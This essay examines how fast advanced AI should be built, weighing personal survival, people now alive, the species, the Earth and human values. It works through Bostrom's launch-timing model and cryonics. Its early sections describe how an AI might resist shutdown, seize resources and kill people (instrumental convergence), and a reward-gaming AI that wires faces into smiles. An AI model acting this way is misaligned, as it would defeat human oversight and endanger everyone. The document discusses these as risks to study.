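# Personal survival, the human species, the Earth and human values: what should count in judging how fast to build advanced AI

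## Five things that might survive, and how they come apart

Companies in several countries are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans at most kinds of work, and people disagree sharply about how fast they should go. Some want to speed up, largely for the sake of medicine and prosperity. Others want to slow down or stop because they think the result could kill everyone. They disagree partly about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is and how quickly research can make it safer, and partly about what deserves protection. Someone may want to protect their own life, the eight billion people now alive, the human species, the living Earth, or the things humans care about, and a pace that suits one of these can be bad for another.

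### Superintelligence and catastrophe risk

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field, including AI design. Nobody has built one yet, but according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in late 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving".

US government documents now use "Super Intelligence" much more loosely than the debate over pace, which keeps the older, narrower sense. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new phrase covers everything federal law already counts as AI, including simple systems that make predictions or recommendations.

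The hope of longer life rests on medical research. A superintelligence could do the work of a great many excellent scientists at high speed, and it might find treatments for the diseases of old age and eventually for ageing itself. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates that anyone who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. The calculation assumes that medicine could keep a body at that age indefinitely, which is a conjecture.

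The fear that AI will kill everyone starts from the difficulty of giving an advanced system the right goals. Engineers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their goals, and they have no reliable way to check what a system has learnt to pursue. Many different final goals would give a system reason to gather resources, increase its abilities and stop people from switching it off, a claim philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. If the system were also far more capable than people, it could do these things despite their resistance. People might then die because they were obstacles to its goals, or because it used the land, energy and materials they depend on for something else. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) describes possible methods, including lethal drones, synthetic pathogens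 and attacks on the systems that run finance, farming and government. Torres describes them to examine their ethics, and is sceptical that events will go this way.

The catastrophe risk, often written P(doom), is the probability that launching a superintelligence kills everyone. Torres cites estimates of about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

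These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years, so it allows for the chance that nobody builds such a system in that time. It also covers every "existential catastrophe", which includes extinction and kinds of permanent ruin that leave survivors. Irving's estimate is the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. All of the numbers are personal judgements, because there is no record of past launches to calculate a frequency from.

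Much of the argument is about timing, because people who expect the worst from advanced AI can still value its benefits. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *The Problem* (2024), expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yet Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created such minds. They reject the choice between building them now and never building them, and ask for time to do the work properly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds that most people underestimate both the benefits and the dangers. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) calls the risks the only thing standing between people and a fundamentally positive future.

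Delay allows further research, which may lower the catastrophe risk. Safety progress is the yearly rate of that reduction. Background mortality is a person's yearly chance of dying of ordinary causes during the delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly three-quarters of one per cent of the world's population. Background extinction risk is humanity's yearly chance of ending through a cause other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic.

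The difference between these last two quantities already divides some of the parties. If nothing changes, almost everyone now alive would die during a century of waiting, but the wait need not harm the species, because births would make up for the deaths.

### The five objects of concern

An object of concern is something whose survival a person wants AI strategy to protect. The narrowest is personal survival, meaning a person's own continued life, measured by their remaining life expectancy. Aporia's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* is a first-hand account of how this concern can conflict with a wider one. Its author, who accepts the label "AI doomer", had a stroke that left him in constant pain. He opposes rapid progress in AI because he thinks it would probably end in human extinction, but he also thinks it may be his only way to recover his health.

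"Existing people" means everyone alive now, taken together, and the measure for them is average remaining life expectancy, which Bostrom rounds to 40 years. Remaining life expectancy varies widely, so a treatment that arrives in fifteen years might raise the average a great deal and still come too late for most people who are now 85. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore favour different dates if one counts only herself and the other counts all existing people.

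Species survival is the continued existence of humanity, whichever individuals make it up. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares humanity with a forest. Keeping a forest going requires planting new trees as old ones die, but not preserving any particular tree. Likewise, the species can last for a very long time even though all its members die.

The living Earth means the planet's ecosystems and the other species in them. These were here long before people and could outlast them.

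Human values survive if humans or their successors continue to pursue what humans care about, such as science, art, friendship and justice. Because successors count, human values could survive even if the species did not. The word "humanity" can obscure this distinction. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a sufficiently intelligent machine. Finneron-Burns rejects that usage. On her account, humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if machines replace people, however well the machines do. Torres points out that two people can both say "we should avoid human extinction" while one of them is working to replace *Homo sapiens* and the other would find that repugnant. Below, "the species" means *Homo sapiens*, and whatever machine successors may achieve counts only towards the survival of human values.

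### Three distinctions

Two people can want to protect the same thing for different reasons, and those reasons affect how much risk they will accept.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, who in Bostrom's 2026 paper are people who already exist. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better or worse even if it is no better or worse for any existing person, for example because more good lives are lived in it. The two views disagree about an older thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, who imagined a drug that greatly lengthens life in a world that can hold only so many people, so that only half as many would live over a long period. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET 2009) agrees that, on his assumptions, the total sum of happiness is greater without the drug, while a typical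 individual has a better life with it. Someone who adds up happiness across all possible people would therefore reject the drug, but someone who considers how it affects the people who take it would not. Singer (2012) later offered a reason for preferring fewer and longer lives, which is that only people who come into existence know what death takes from them, while those who never exist cannot know what they are missing.

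A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about. Someone may want the species to continue because her work on a cure or a cathedral would seem pointless without people to use it. For her, the species has instrumental value, and in principle something else could serve the same purpose. Someone else may think humanity's existence is good in itself, and on that view nothing could replace it. The distinction also applies to the Earth, which people may want to protect for its own sake or for the food and climate it provides.

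The remaining pair is welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person, and preference, which is what the person wants. Many preferences concern things that will never affect that person's life. A grandmother may want her great-grandchildren's children to flourish, and she may accept a shorter life to make that more likely. A calculation in years of life leaves out this preference, even though an existing person holds it. Counting only existing people is therefore compatible with caring about what happens after they die, as long as the count includes their preferences as well as their welfare. Some philosophers hold that welfare is getting what one wants, which makes the two more alike, but most versions of that theory exclude wants as remote as the grandmother's.

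### Five cases

The table lists five imagined futures. In the columns for oneself and for existing people, "yes" means people alive today are still living in that future. "Open" means the outcome depends on details not given in the description.

| What happens | Oneself | Existing people | The species | The Earth | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at about 80 and children carry on | No | No | Yes | Open | Yes |
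| The present generation stops ageing and has no children | Yes | Yes | For a time | Open | For a time |
| All humans die and AI systems continue human projects | No | No | No | Open | Yes |
| Humans live on under an AI that ignores what they value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| Humans die out and the rest of nature lives on | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Dying at about 80 and leaving children behind is roughly how the world works now. Every existing person eventually dies, but most people do not regard that as the failure of humanity. An ageless generation without children could do extremely well for millennia, in a future that a defender of the species would call a slow extinction. If eight billion people each had a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year, and nobody had children, the population would halve about every 970 years and the last person would die after more than 30,000 years.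 This calculation assumes that deaths are independent, and a single disaster could end the species much sooner.

If AI systems carry on human projects after all humans have died, how we should judge that outcome depends on whether the projects or the people mattered. Writers call this replacement AI succession. In an earlier article for Salon (2023), Torres named three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, and final extinction occurs when it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs when there are successors but they lack some attribute that matters, which on many accounts includes consciousness. A future in which machines continue human science and art is thus a terminal extinction but not a final one. Whether it is also a normative extinction depends on whether the machines have the attributes that matter, which an observer might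 be unable to tell from their achievements.

Humans who lived on under an indifferent AI could still hold their values, but those values would play no part in the decisions that shaped the world. Finneron-Burns describes two thought experiments close to this. In "The Stupid Virus" an infection removes people's ability to reason, and in "Hell on Earth" everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She concludes that in both cases human beings survive but humanity does not. An indifferent AI might treat people better than this, keeping them healthy and comfortable for centuries, much as a kind owner keeps a pet. Judged only by length of life and comfort, that outcome would count as a success.

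If humans die out and nature survives, it matters a great deal how humans die out. Torres imagines an AI that uses honest argument to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that the species disappears over 120 years without anyone's life being cut short. A plague that killed everyone in a week would have the same marks in the table, but almost everybody would think it far worse. An AI catastrophe also wouldn't reliably spare nature, because a system that took over the planet's resources for its own ends might leave forests and oceans no better off than people.

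### What is left after the deaths

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the process is. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what is lost once humanity is gone, such as later lives, unfinished work and everything that depends on people to keep it alive.

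The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the disagreement by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. If only the deaths count, the second war is only slightly worse than the first. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might have a very long future. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, replies that such a view can still treat extinction as the worst catastrophe. It would have the highest possible number of victims, and people who knew that nobody would come after them might suffer a despair that other disasters do not cause.

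An invented example shows how the same issue arises with AI. Suppose that without superintelligence everyone has 40 years left to live and humanity then continues. Suppose also that launching it quickly brings a 10% chance that everyone dies at once and a 90% chance that everyone lives another 100 years. The launch raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 90, even after counting the eight billion deaths in the 10% case. Leaving background extinction risk aside, it also raises the chance that humanity ends by ten percentage points. If only life-years count, the launch is a clear gain. The positions disagree about whether the end of humanity matters in addition to the deaths already counted.

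## The case for counting one's own survival

Some people would accept a dangerous launch of superintelligence because they expect ordinary medicine to advance too slowly to save them, think a superintelligence might, and prefer a gamble to certain death. The frankest of them want developers to delay the launch for safety, but only until the last moment that would still save them and the people they love. They do not claim that this would be best for the world. Some add that a splendid future means nothing to them if nobody they care about lives to see it.

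Bostrom compares a launch to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live for several months without the operation, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. The operation could kill him at once or give him many more years in better health. The patient risks only his own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, but the comparison explains why someone thinking only of himself might accept very bad odds. Suppose he has ten years left and a successful launch would give him 1,400, Bostrom's figure. Compared with never launching, even a launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone would raise his life expectancy, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years averages 14 years.

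*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* argues that, for people now alive, benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) such as extreme longevity may justify a much higher chance of death than anyone would accept on behalf of all future generations. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

The economist James Miller, who described his stroke in Aporia, faces a version of this choice in his own treatment. The stroke came from a cavernoma, a cluster of fragile blood vessels, so deep in his brain that surgery would be extremely risky. Radiation treatment offers no immediate benefit but might lower his risk of another stroke over several years. With regular monitoring alone, that risk is a few per cent a year. His doctors disagreed, and he has chosen to wait, partly because of what he expects from AI. If AI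 kills everyone, a risky treatment will have gained him little, and if AI speeds up medicine, a much safer operation may be available within a few years. Deciding when to launch advanced AI involves the same trade-off between a safer procedure later and the danger of not living to receive it.

### The one-year rule

The useful comparison is between launching now and launching a year from now. Let p₀ be the catastrophe risk if developers launch now, p₁ the risk if they launch in a year, and d a particular person's chance of dying during that year. If developers launch now, she survives with probability 1 − p₀. If they wait, she must survive both the year and the launch, and her chance of doing so is (1 − d)(1 − p₁). Waiting improves her chances when

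(1 − d)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀,

which rearranges to

p₀ − p₁ > d(1 − p₁).

Waiting a year helps her if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than her chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that the later launch succeeds. The chance of success is included because an ordinary death during the wait deprives her of a future after the launch only if she would have survived the launch.

The table applies the rule to a healthy 30-year-old, with an assumed 0.1% chance of dying each year, and an 80-year-old, with an assumed 5% chance. These are round numbers for illustration, and real rates vary with country, sex and health.

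| Catastrophe risk if developers launch now | Fall needed to justify a year's wait, 30-year-old | Fall needed to justify a year's wait, 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 points | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 0.08 points | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 0.05 points | 2.6 points |
| 80% | 0.02 points | 1.1 points |

If the risk now is 20%, the 30-year-old should want the extra year as long as it lowers the risk to 19.9%, while the 80-year-old should want it only if the risk falls below 15.8%. If the risk now is 5%, the 80-year-old gains nothing by waiting, even if the extra year removes the risk completely, because he is as likely to die during that year as from a launch now.

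Now suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. The first year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. That is only about half the reduction the 80-year-old needs to justify waiting, so he should want an immediate launch. It is far more than the 30-year-old needs, so she should keep waiting, although her case for waiting weakens as each year's improvement gets smaller and her own chance of dying rises. If that chance doubles about every nine years, from 0.1% at 30 to about 5% at 80, her best launch date is about 17 years away, when she would be 47 and the catastrophe risk would be a little over 3%.

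The rule leaves out the value of the year a person lives while waiting. That makes little difference to the 80-year-old if a successful launch would give him 1,400 years, but it matters for the youngest adults. On Bostrom's figures, a healthy person in her early twenties already has the death rate that a successful launch would give her, so an earlier launch would not make her next year safer. If only years of life count, she loses nothing by waiting, even if the risk from the launch does not fall. The omission also matters if the new medicine is less powerful. If success gave the 80-year-old only 40 more years, a fall in risk from 20% to about 18.4% would be enough to make him wait.

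Disasters also add to a person's chance of dying during the delay. Bostrom points out that a big nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered. These dangers change the calculation most for the young. An extra 0.5% risk of death each year would multiply the 30-year-old's chance of dying by six but increase the 80-year-old's by only a tenth.

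### Age and health

Illness has the same effect on the calculation as age. A 30-year-old with a disease that kills 5% of patients each year has as much reason to hurry as the 80-year-old. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable should tend to prefer earlier dates, because they would lose less if the launch failed and gain more if it succeeded.

Bostrom thinks that people who expect the very old to have little interest in more life are confusing old age with the pain, loneliness and loss of abilities that now come with it. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over by Joel Tsevat and colleagues. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time, and patients who were still alive a year later were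 even more reluctant. The finding supports Bostrom's view that old people value additional life. It also counts against the idea that frail people have little to lose, since someone who would not give up two months of a remaining year to spend the other ten in excellent health may be wary of an AI launch that could take the whole year from them.

Many people who argue from self-interest also count the people close to them, which can make their preferred launch date earlier or later. An old man might accept a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, who have more time to wait, and a young woman might want an earlier one for the sake of her parents. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out across the population, but they may still be decisive for one person, such as a healthy 30-year-old whose mother is dying.

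The failed launches considered so far end in a quick death. Miller fears that another stroke will leave him conscious and in unbearable pain but unable to move or communicate, which would be worse than death. He thinks advanced AI could do something comparable to everyone. In his example, developers reward an AI for making people smile, and it eventually takes control and wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Anyone who gives such outcomes more than a negligible probability has a selfish reason for caution that a count of life-years leaves out.

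### How much the young gain from speed

One reply to the self-interested argument is that most people in their twenties and thirties will probably live to see AGI anyway. A 2023 calculation combined US death rates with forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast for AGI was 2034. The calculation gave an American born in 2001 a 10% chance of dying before AGI, a 35% chance of dying because of it and a 43% chance of living to see a cure for ageing. In most of the remaining cases, AI did not kill everyone but nobody ever cured ageing.

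If these figures are right, faster development can reduce only the 10% for such a person, and it may increase the 35%, which safety research aims to reduce. However, the 35% came from a personal and fairly pessimistic estimate of the risk. A second run used a later median date for AGI, 2056, and a catastrophe risk that fell from 15% to 1% by 2060. In that run, most people had a 1–4% chance of dying because of AGI, and dying before it arrived became one of the two most likely outcomes. The self-interested case for speed is therefore strongest for someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and will take decades to arrive unless development speeds up.

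The expected date has since moved closer. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a 30-year-old has about a 0.6% chance of dying before then. The 80-year-old, whose yearly risk keeps rising, has about a 30% chance. Even in 2023, a healthy young adult had perhaps a 1–2% chance of dying before 2034, so most of the 10% figure must have come from the possibility that AGI would take much longer than the median forecast.

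General AI would also not cure ageing immediately. The 2023 calculation allowed an average of five years for a cure, and critics thought this far too quick, because a trial of an ageing treatment has to last long enough for people to age. A five-year lag would matter little to the 30-year-old, but about a quarter of 80-year-olds would die during it.

The same 2023 analysis includes a guess that healthy living and avoiding danger might raise a young person's chance of surviving until AGI by about one percentage point, and that a career in AI safety might lower the risk of catastrophe by a few millionths. If so, these habits would do thousands of times more for her own survival than safety research would. The main reason to do the research is to protect other people, since lowering the risk by one millionth saves about 8,000 lives in expectation when eight billion are at stake. One person's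 efforts to speed AI up would presumably make just as little difference to her own prospects. Self-interest may give her a reason to hope or vote for a certain launch date, but very little reason to devote her career to bringing it about.

### Cryonics

Death before a launch might not be final for everyone. Cryonics means preserving people at low temperature when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors can revive and cure them. Robert Ettinger, a physics instructor, made the first serious proposal in a 1964 book. Moen (2015), in *The case for cryonics*, calls it a speculative practice at the outer edge of science, but argues that its chance of success is small but not negligible.

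Even a modest chance of revival reduces the cost of waiting. If a person who dies during the delay has a chance c of later revival, and revival also depends on the launch going well, then waiting a year helps when

p₀ − p₁ > d(1 − c)(1 − p₁).

If the present risk is 20% and cryonics has a 25% chance of reviving him, the 80-year-old needs the risk to fall by about 3.1 percentage points instead of 4.2. If the chance of revival is 5%, he needs a fall of about 4.0 points, so cryonics barely changes his preference unless it is quite likely to work.

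Nobody has yet revived a preserved person, so any value for c is a guess. Advocates of brain preservation surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a preserved patient could ever be revived. Both questions assumed good preservation. A sudden death or a long delay before cooling may prevent that, so the chance for an ordinary customer is lower.

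Advocates also argue that it is inconsistent to expect superintelligence to cure ageing but dismiss the revival of preserved brains. The argument has some force, because both require extraordinary control over biology. But a preserved brain, unlike that of a living 80-year-old, may already have lost some of the structure that stored its memories, and if that information is gone, no later technology can recover it.

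Bostrom accepts that progress in cryonics would make it reasonable for existing people to wait longer. He thinks there is a decent chance that the technology has been good enough for decades, and that the obstacles are mainly social, including the separation from other people that preservation involves. Hundreds of people have been preserved and thousands more intend to be, a tiny fraction of the number who die every year. Cryonics gives someone willing to sign up a personal reason to be more patient about AI, but so few people use it that it does almost nothing to reduce the loss of life during a delay.

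### Life extension without superintelligence

Medicine that slowed ageing would reduce the harm of waiting more directly, because it would lower people's chance of dying each year. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without AGI. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, because that wait would harm existing people less than a ten-year wait would now. Under the one-year rule, if the 80-year-old's yearly chance of dying dropped from 5% to 0.5%, the reduction in risk needed to justify his waiting would drop from 4.2 percentage points to 0.4. Some of this effect could come before the treatment exists, because once people could rely on its arrival, most would expect to live longer and could be more patient about the launch.

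Bostrom expects people to accept longevity medicine more readily than cryonics, although expensive treatments might not reach enough people worldwide to matter much. The bigger problem is that progress has been slow. He also doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most patients.

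Amodei is more hopeful. He wrote on X in August 2026 that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. That is a forecast from the head of an AI company, and the obstacles Bostrom lists would apply to many of the cures. But if AI short of superintelligence did cure most disease, many people who now want a launch to save their own lives would have much less reason to hurry. Bostrom counts the potential for such medical progress as a further reason to pause as late as possible, because a later pause would leave the world with more capable AI to use for research while it waited.

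## The case for counting the lives of everyone now alive

People of different ages would choose different launch dates, but a launch would affect everyone at once, so anyone who wants to protect all existing people has to weigh the interests of the old against those of the young. In his paper, Bostrom does this by looking for the launch date that maximizes the average remaining life expectancy of everyone now alive. On many of his assumptions, a fairly high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting and the best delay is no more than a few years.

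Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom starts his case by answering that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. He therefore compares humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. He prefers this to some critics' comparison with Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play. One reader objected that a patient decides about his own operation, whereas Bostrom works out what a planner should choose for everybody. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is fair, but launching superintelligence would still endanger people who had refused to take the risk.

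The paper leaves the impersonal view, which also counts the future lives that extinction would prevent, for later work. In discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, though it may be part of a more plausible view. He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Launching now or never

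The simplest calculation compares an immediate launch with no launch at all. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives existing people 40 more years on average. After a successful launch he gives them 1,400. If x is the catastrophe risk, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on how much life a successful launch would add. If people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. It also depends on how many people get the treatment. If only a tenth of the population ever receives it and everyone else still has 40 years, the average after a successful launch is 176 years and the limit drops to 77%. If only one person in a hundred receives it, the limit is about 25%.

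Bostrom says it would be misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that building advanced AI would raise average life expectancy at any risk below that level, and an average doesn't reflect how the deaths are distributed. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would produce the same average as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. A reader used this comparison against the paper. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone faced the same odds. Both answers rely on considerations other than life expectancy, so they support the reader's point that life expectancy alone cannot show which risks are acceptable.

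Another reader objected that the same reasoning would have required every earlier generation to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. On these numbers, the risk would have been justified only if the chance of success was at least 3%, and no supposed elixir of life ever had that chance. Even so, 3% is a low threshold for risking everyone's life.

### Finding the best date

Developers can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's timing model uses four quantities:

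- m0 is the yearly death rate before a launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p0 is the catastrophe risk if developers launch now.
- r is the speed of safety progress. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

If the launch comes after t years, average remaining life expectancy is

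E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1.

The first term is the time an average person lives before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she can then expect. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now.

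Under the formula, developers should wait until the catastrophe risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) and then launch. At that level, waiting a little longer would lose as many expected years of life to ordinary deaths as it would save by making the launch safer. This is the one-year rule from the previous section applied to an average person, counting the time she lives while waiting.

Suppose the risk now is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r is about 0.105 and the target is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The expression in square brackets is 1.074, and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing by r gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

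Missing that date slightly would change life expectancy very little. An immediate launch gives an average of 1,120 years of life, and launching after eight months adds only about ten months. Waiting five years instead would shorten life expectancy by about 27 years, or 2.4%, and lower the risk at launch to just under 12%. A reader who rebuilt the model found that someone willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years.

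Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 50%, progress of 1% a year is too slow to be worth waiting for, so the best wait is zero. At 10% a year it is 9.4 years. At 50% a year it falls to 3.9 years and at 90% to 1.7, because most of the safety work is soon done. The longest waits come from a very high starting risk combined with slow progress. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives about 31 years. Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, an error that the same reader found.

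### The death rate in the model

The 2.5% yearly death rate is a weak point in the model. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by 40, which would be right only if people died at the same rate throughout their lives. The actual global death rate is about 0.76% a year, less than a third of the model's figure. On the round numbers in the previous section, 2.5% is the death rate of a 71-year-old, and the model applies it to everyone permanently. Over the eight-month wait worked out above, this gives more than 130 million ordinary deaths, while the real number would be about 42 million.

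The model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay. A better version starts from the real death rate and lets it rise as the people now alive get older. If the rate starts at 0.76% and grows by about 3.7% a year, their average remaining life is still 40 years, and the rate takes about 32 years to reach 2.5%. The target keeps the same form, with the current death rate in place of m0. The table compares the two versions for safety progress of 10% a year.

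| Catastrophe risk now | Best wait, constant death rate of 2.5% | Best wait, death rate rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | About 8 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 15 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | About 18 years |

The correction doesn't change the 97% limit, which depends only on the averages of 40 and 1,400 years, but it greatly weakens the case for hurrying when the risk is moderate. If the risk starts at 20%, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 8%, rather than 19% as calculated without the correction. On these assumptions, someone who counts only existing people would still want a launch within a couple of decades, but would have good reason to support a delay of several years first.

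### Whether the wait would ever end

One reader of the paper thought the model could never lead to a launch. Suppose it gives a best wait of three years. A year later, the people then alive would still have 40 years left on average, so rerunning the model would give three years again, and so on forever.

The objection fails because the catastrophe risk has fallen in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After one year the risk is 45%, and the same formula gives 8.4 years. The target stays at 18.6% no matter when someone does the calculation, and each year brings the risk closer to it. If safety progress stopped, waiting longer would bring no benefit, and the best date would be now for any risk below 97%.

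Each new calculation in the corrected version would include the children born since the last one, so the population as a whole would not age and its death rate would stay near 0.76%. The target would therefore stay at about 6%, and the launch in the 20% case would be about 11 years away instead of about 8.

Bostrom worries that a launch could be delayed endlessly. Decision-makers might balk each time the moment comes, as someone who has decided to swim may balk at the cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, since younger people with the same preference might replace them as they age. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing.

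### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

So far every year of life has counted equally, whenever it comes and however good it is. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3% a year. The life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch then counts as about 33 years, and the 40 years expected without superintelligence count as about 18. This makes success worth less than twice as much as the present situation, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

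A successful launch might also make life better. If it made life twice as good, that limit would rise again, to about 72%, and the best launch dates would move earlier. But with 3% discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, any risk above about 34% is a reason to wait, even if the future after success would be infinitely good, because waiting improves the chance of reaching it. If life after a launch would be much better than life now, discounting can also start to favour speed, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

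The remaining change is to account for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it at once. Bostrom uses a formula, drawn from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Someone with those preferences would take the gamble only if the chance of winning were at least 60%.

The table adds these changes one at a time, using Bostrom's results for safety progress of 10% a year, all of which are based on his constant death rate.

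| What the model counts | Best wait, 20% risk now | Best wait, 50% risk now | Best wait, 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At this speed of progress, no change in values moves the best wait by more than about five years. The choice of values matters much more when progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is zero if only years of life count, but 29 years with discounting. Also counting the better life that would follow success brings the wait back to zero, and adding risk aversion raises it to 4.4 years.

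A great deal of danger also remains after these waits. In the version with risk aversion, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, it is still about 21% on the launch date that is best for the average existing person.

### Priority for the worse off

An average treats a year of life as equally valuable whoever receives it. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the ill and the poor have the most reason to hurry. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

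The argument also needs a measure of who is worst off in lifespan. Counting the years people have left makes the old worst off, so giving them priority favours speed, whereas counting the years people have already lived makes the young worst off and favours delay. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just because he has lived for less time.

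He prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives both patients an equal claim. In rich countries, people now around 80 can probably expect the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people will. By this measure, giving priority to the worse off again favours an earlier launch in those countries. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die very young.

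On another view, about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose years they would otherwise probably have had, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom replies that a successful launch could remove the ills that now make extra years in old age unattractive.

His argument measures how badly off people are by how their lives would go without superintelligence. But a failed launch would change who is worst off, because a five-year-old who died in it would have had a far shorter life than an 80-year-old who died waiting for a later one. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would give the child's death extra weight, and might therefore prefer a later launch. The argument for speed also assumes that the poor and the sick would get the new medicine. If it reached rich countries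 decades before poor ones, people in poor countries would face the same risk from the launch for a much smaller benefit.

### Moving quickly and pausing late

The timing model assumes that developers could launch a superintelligence today and that safety research always advances at the same speed. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment.

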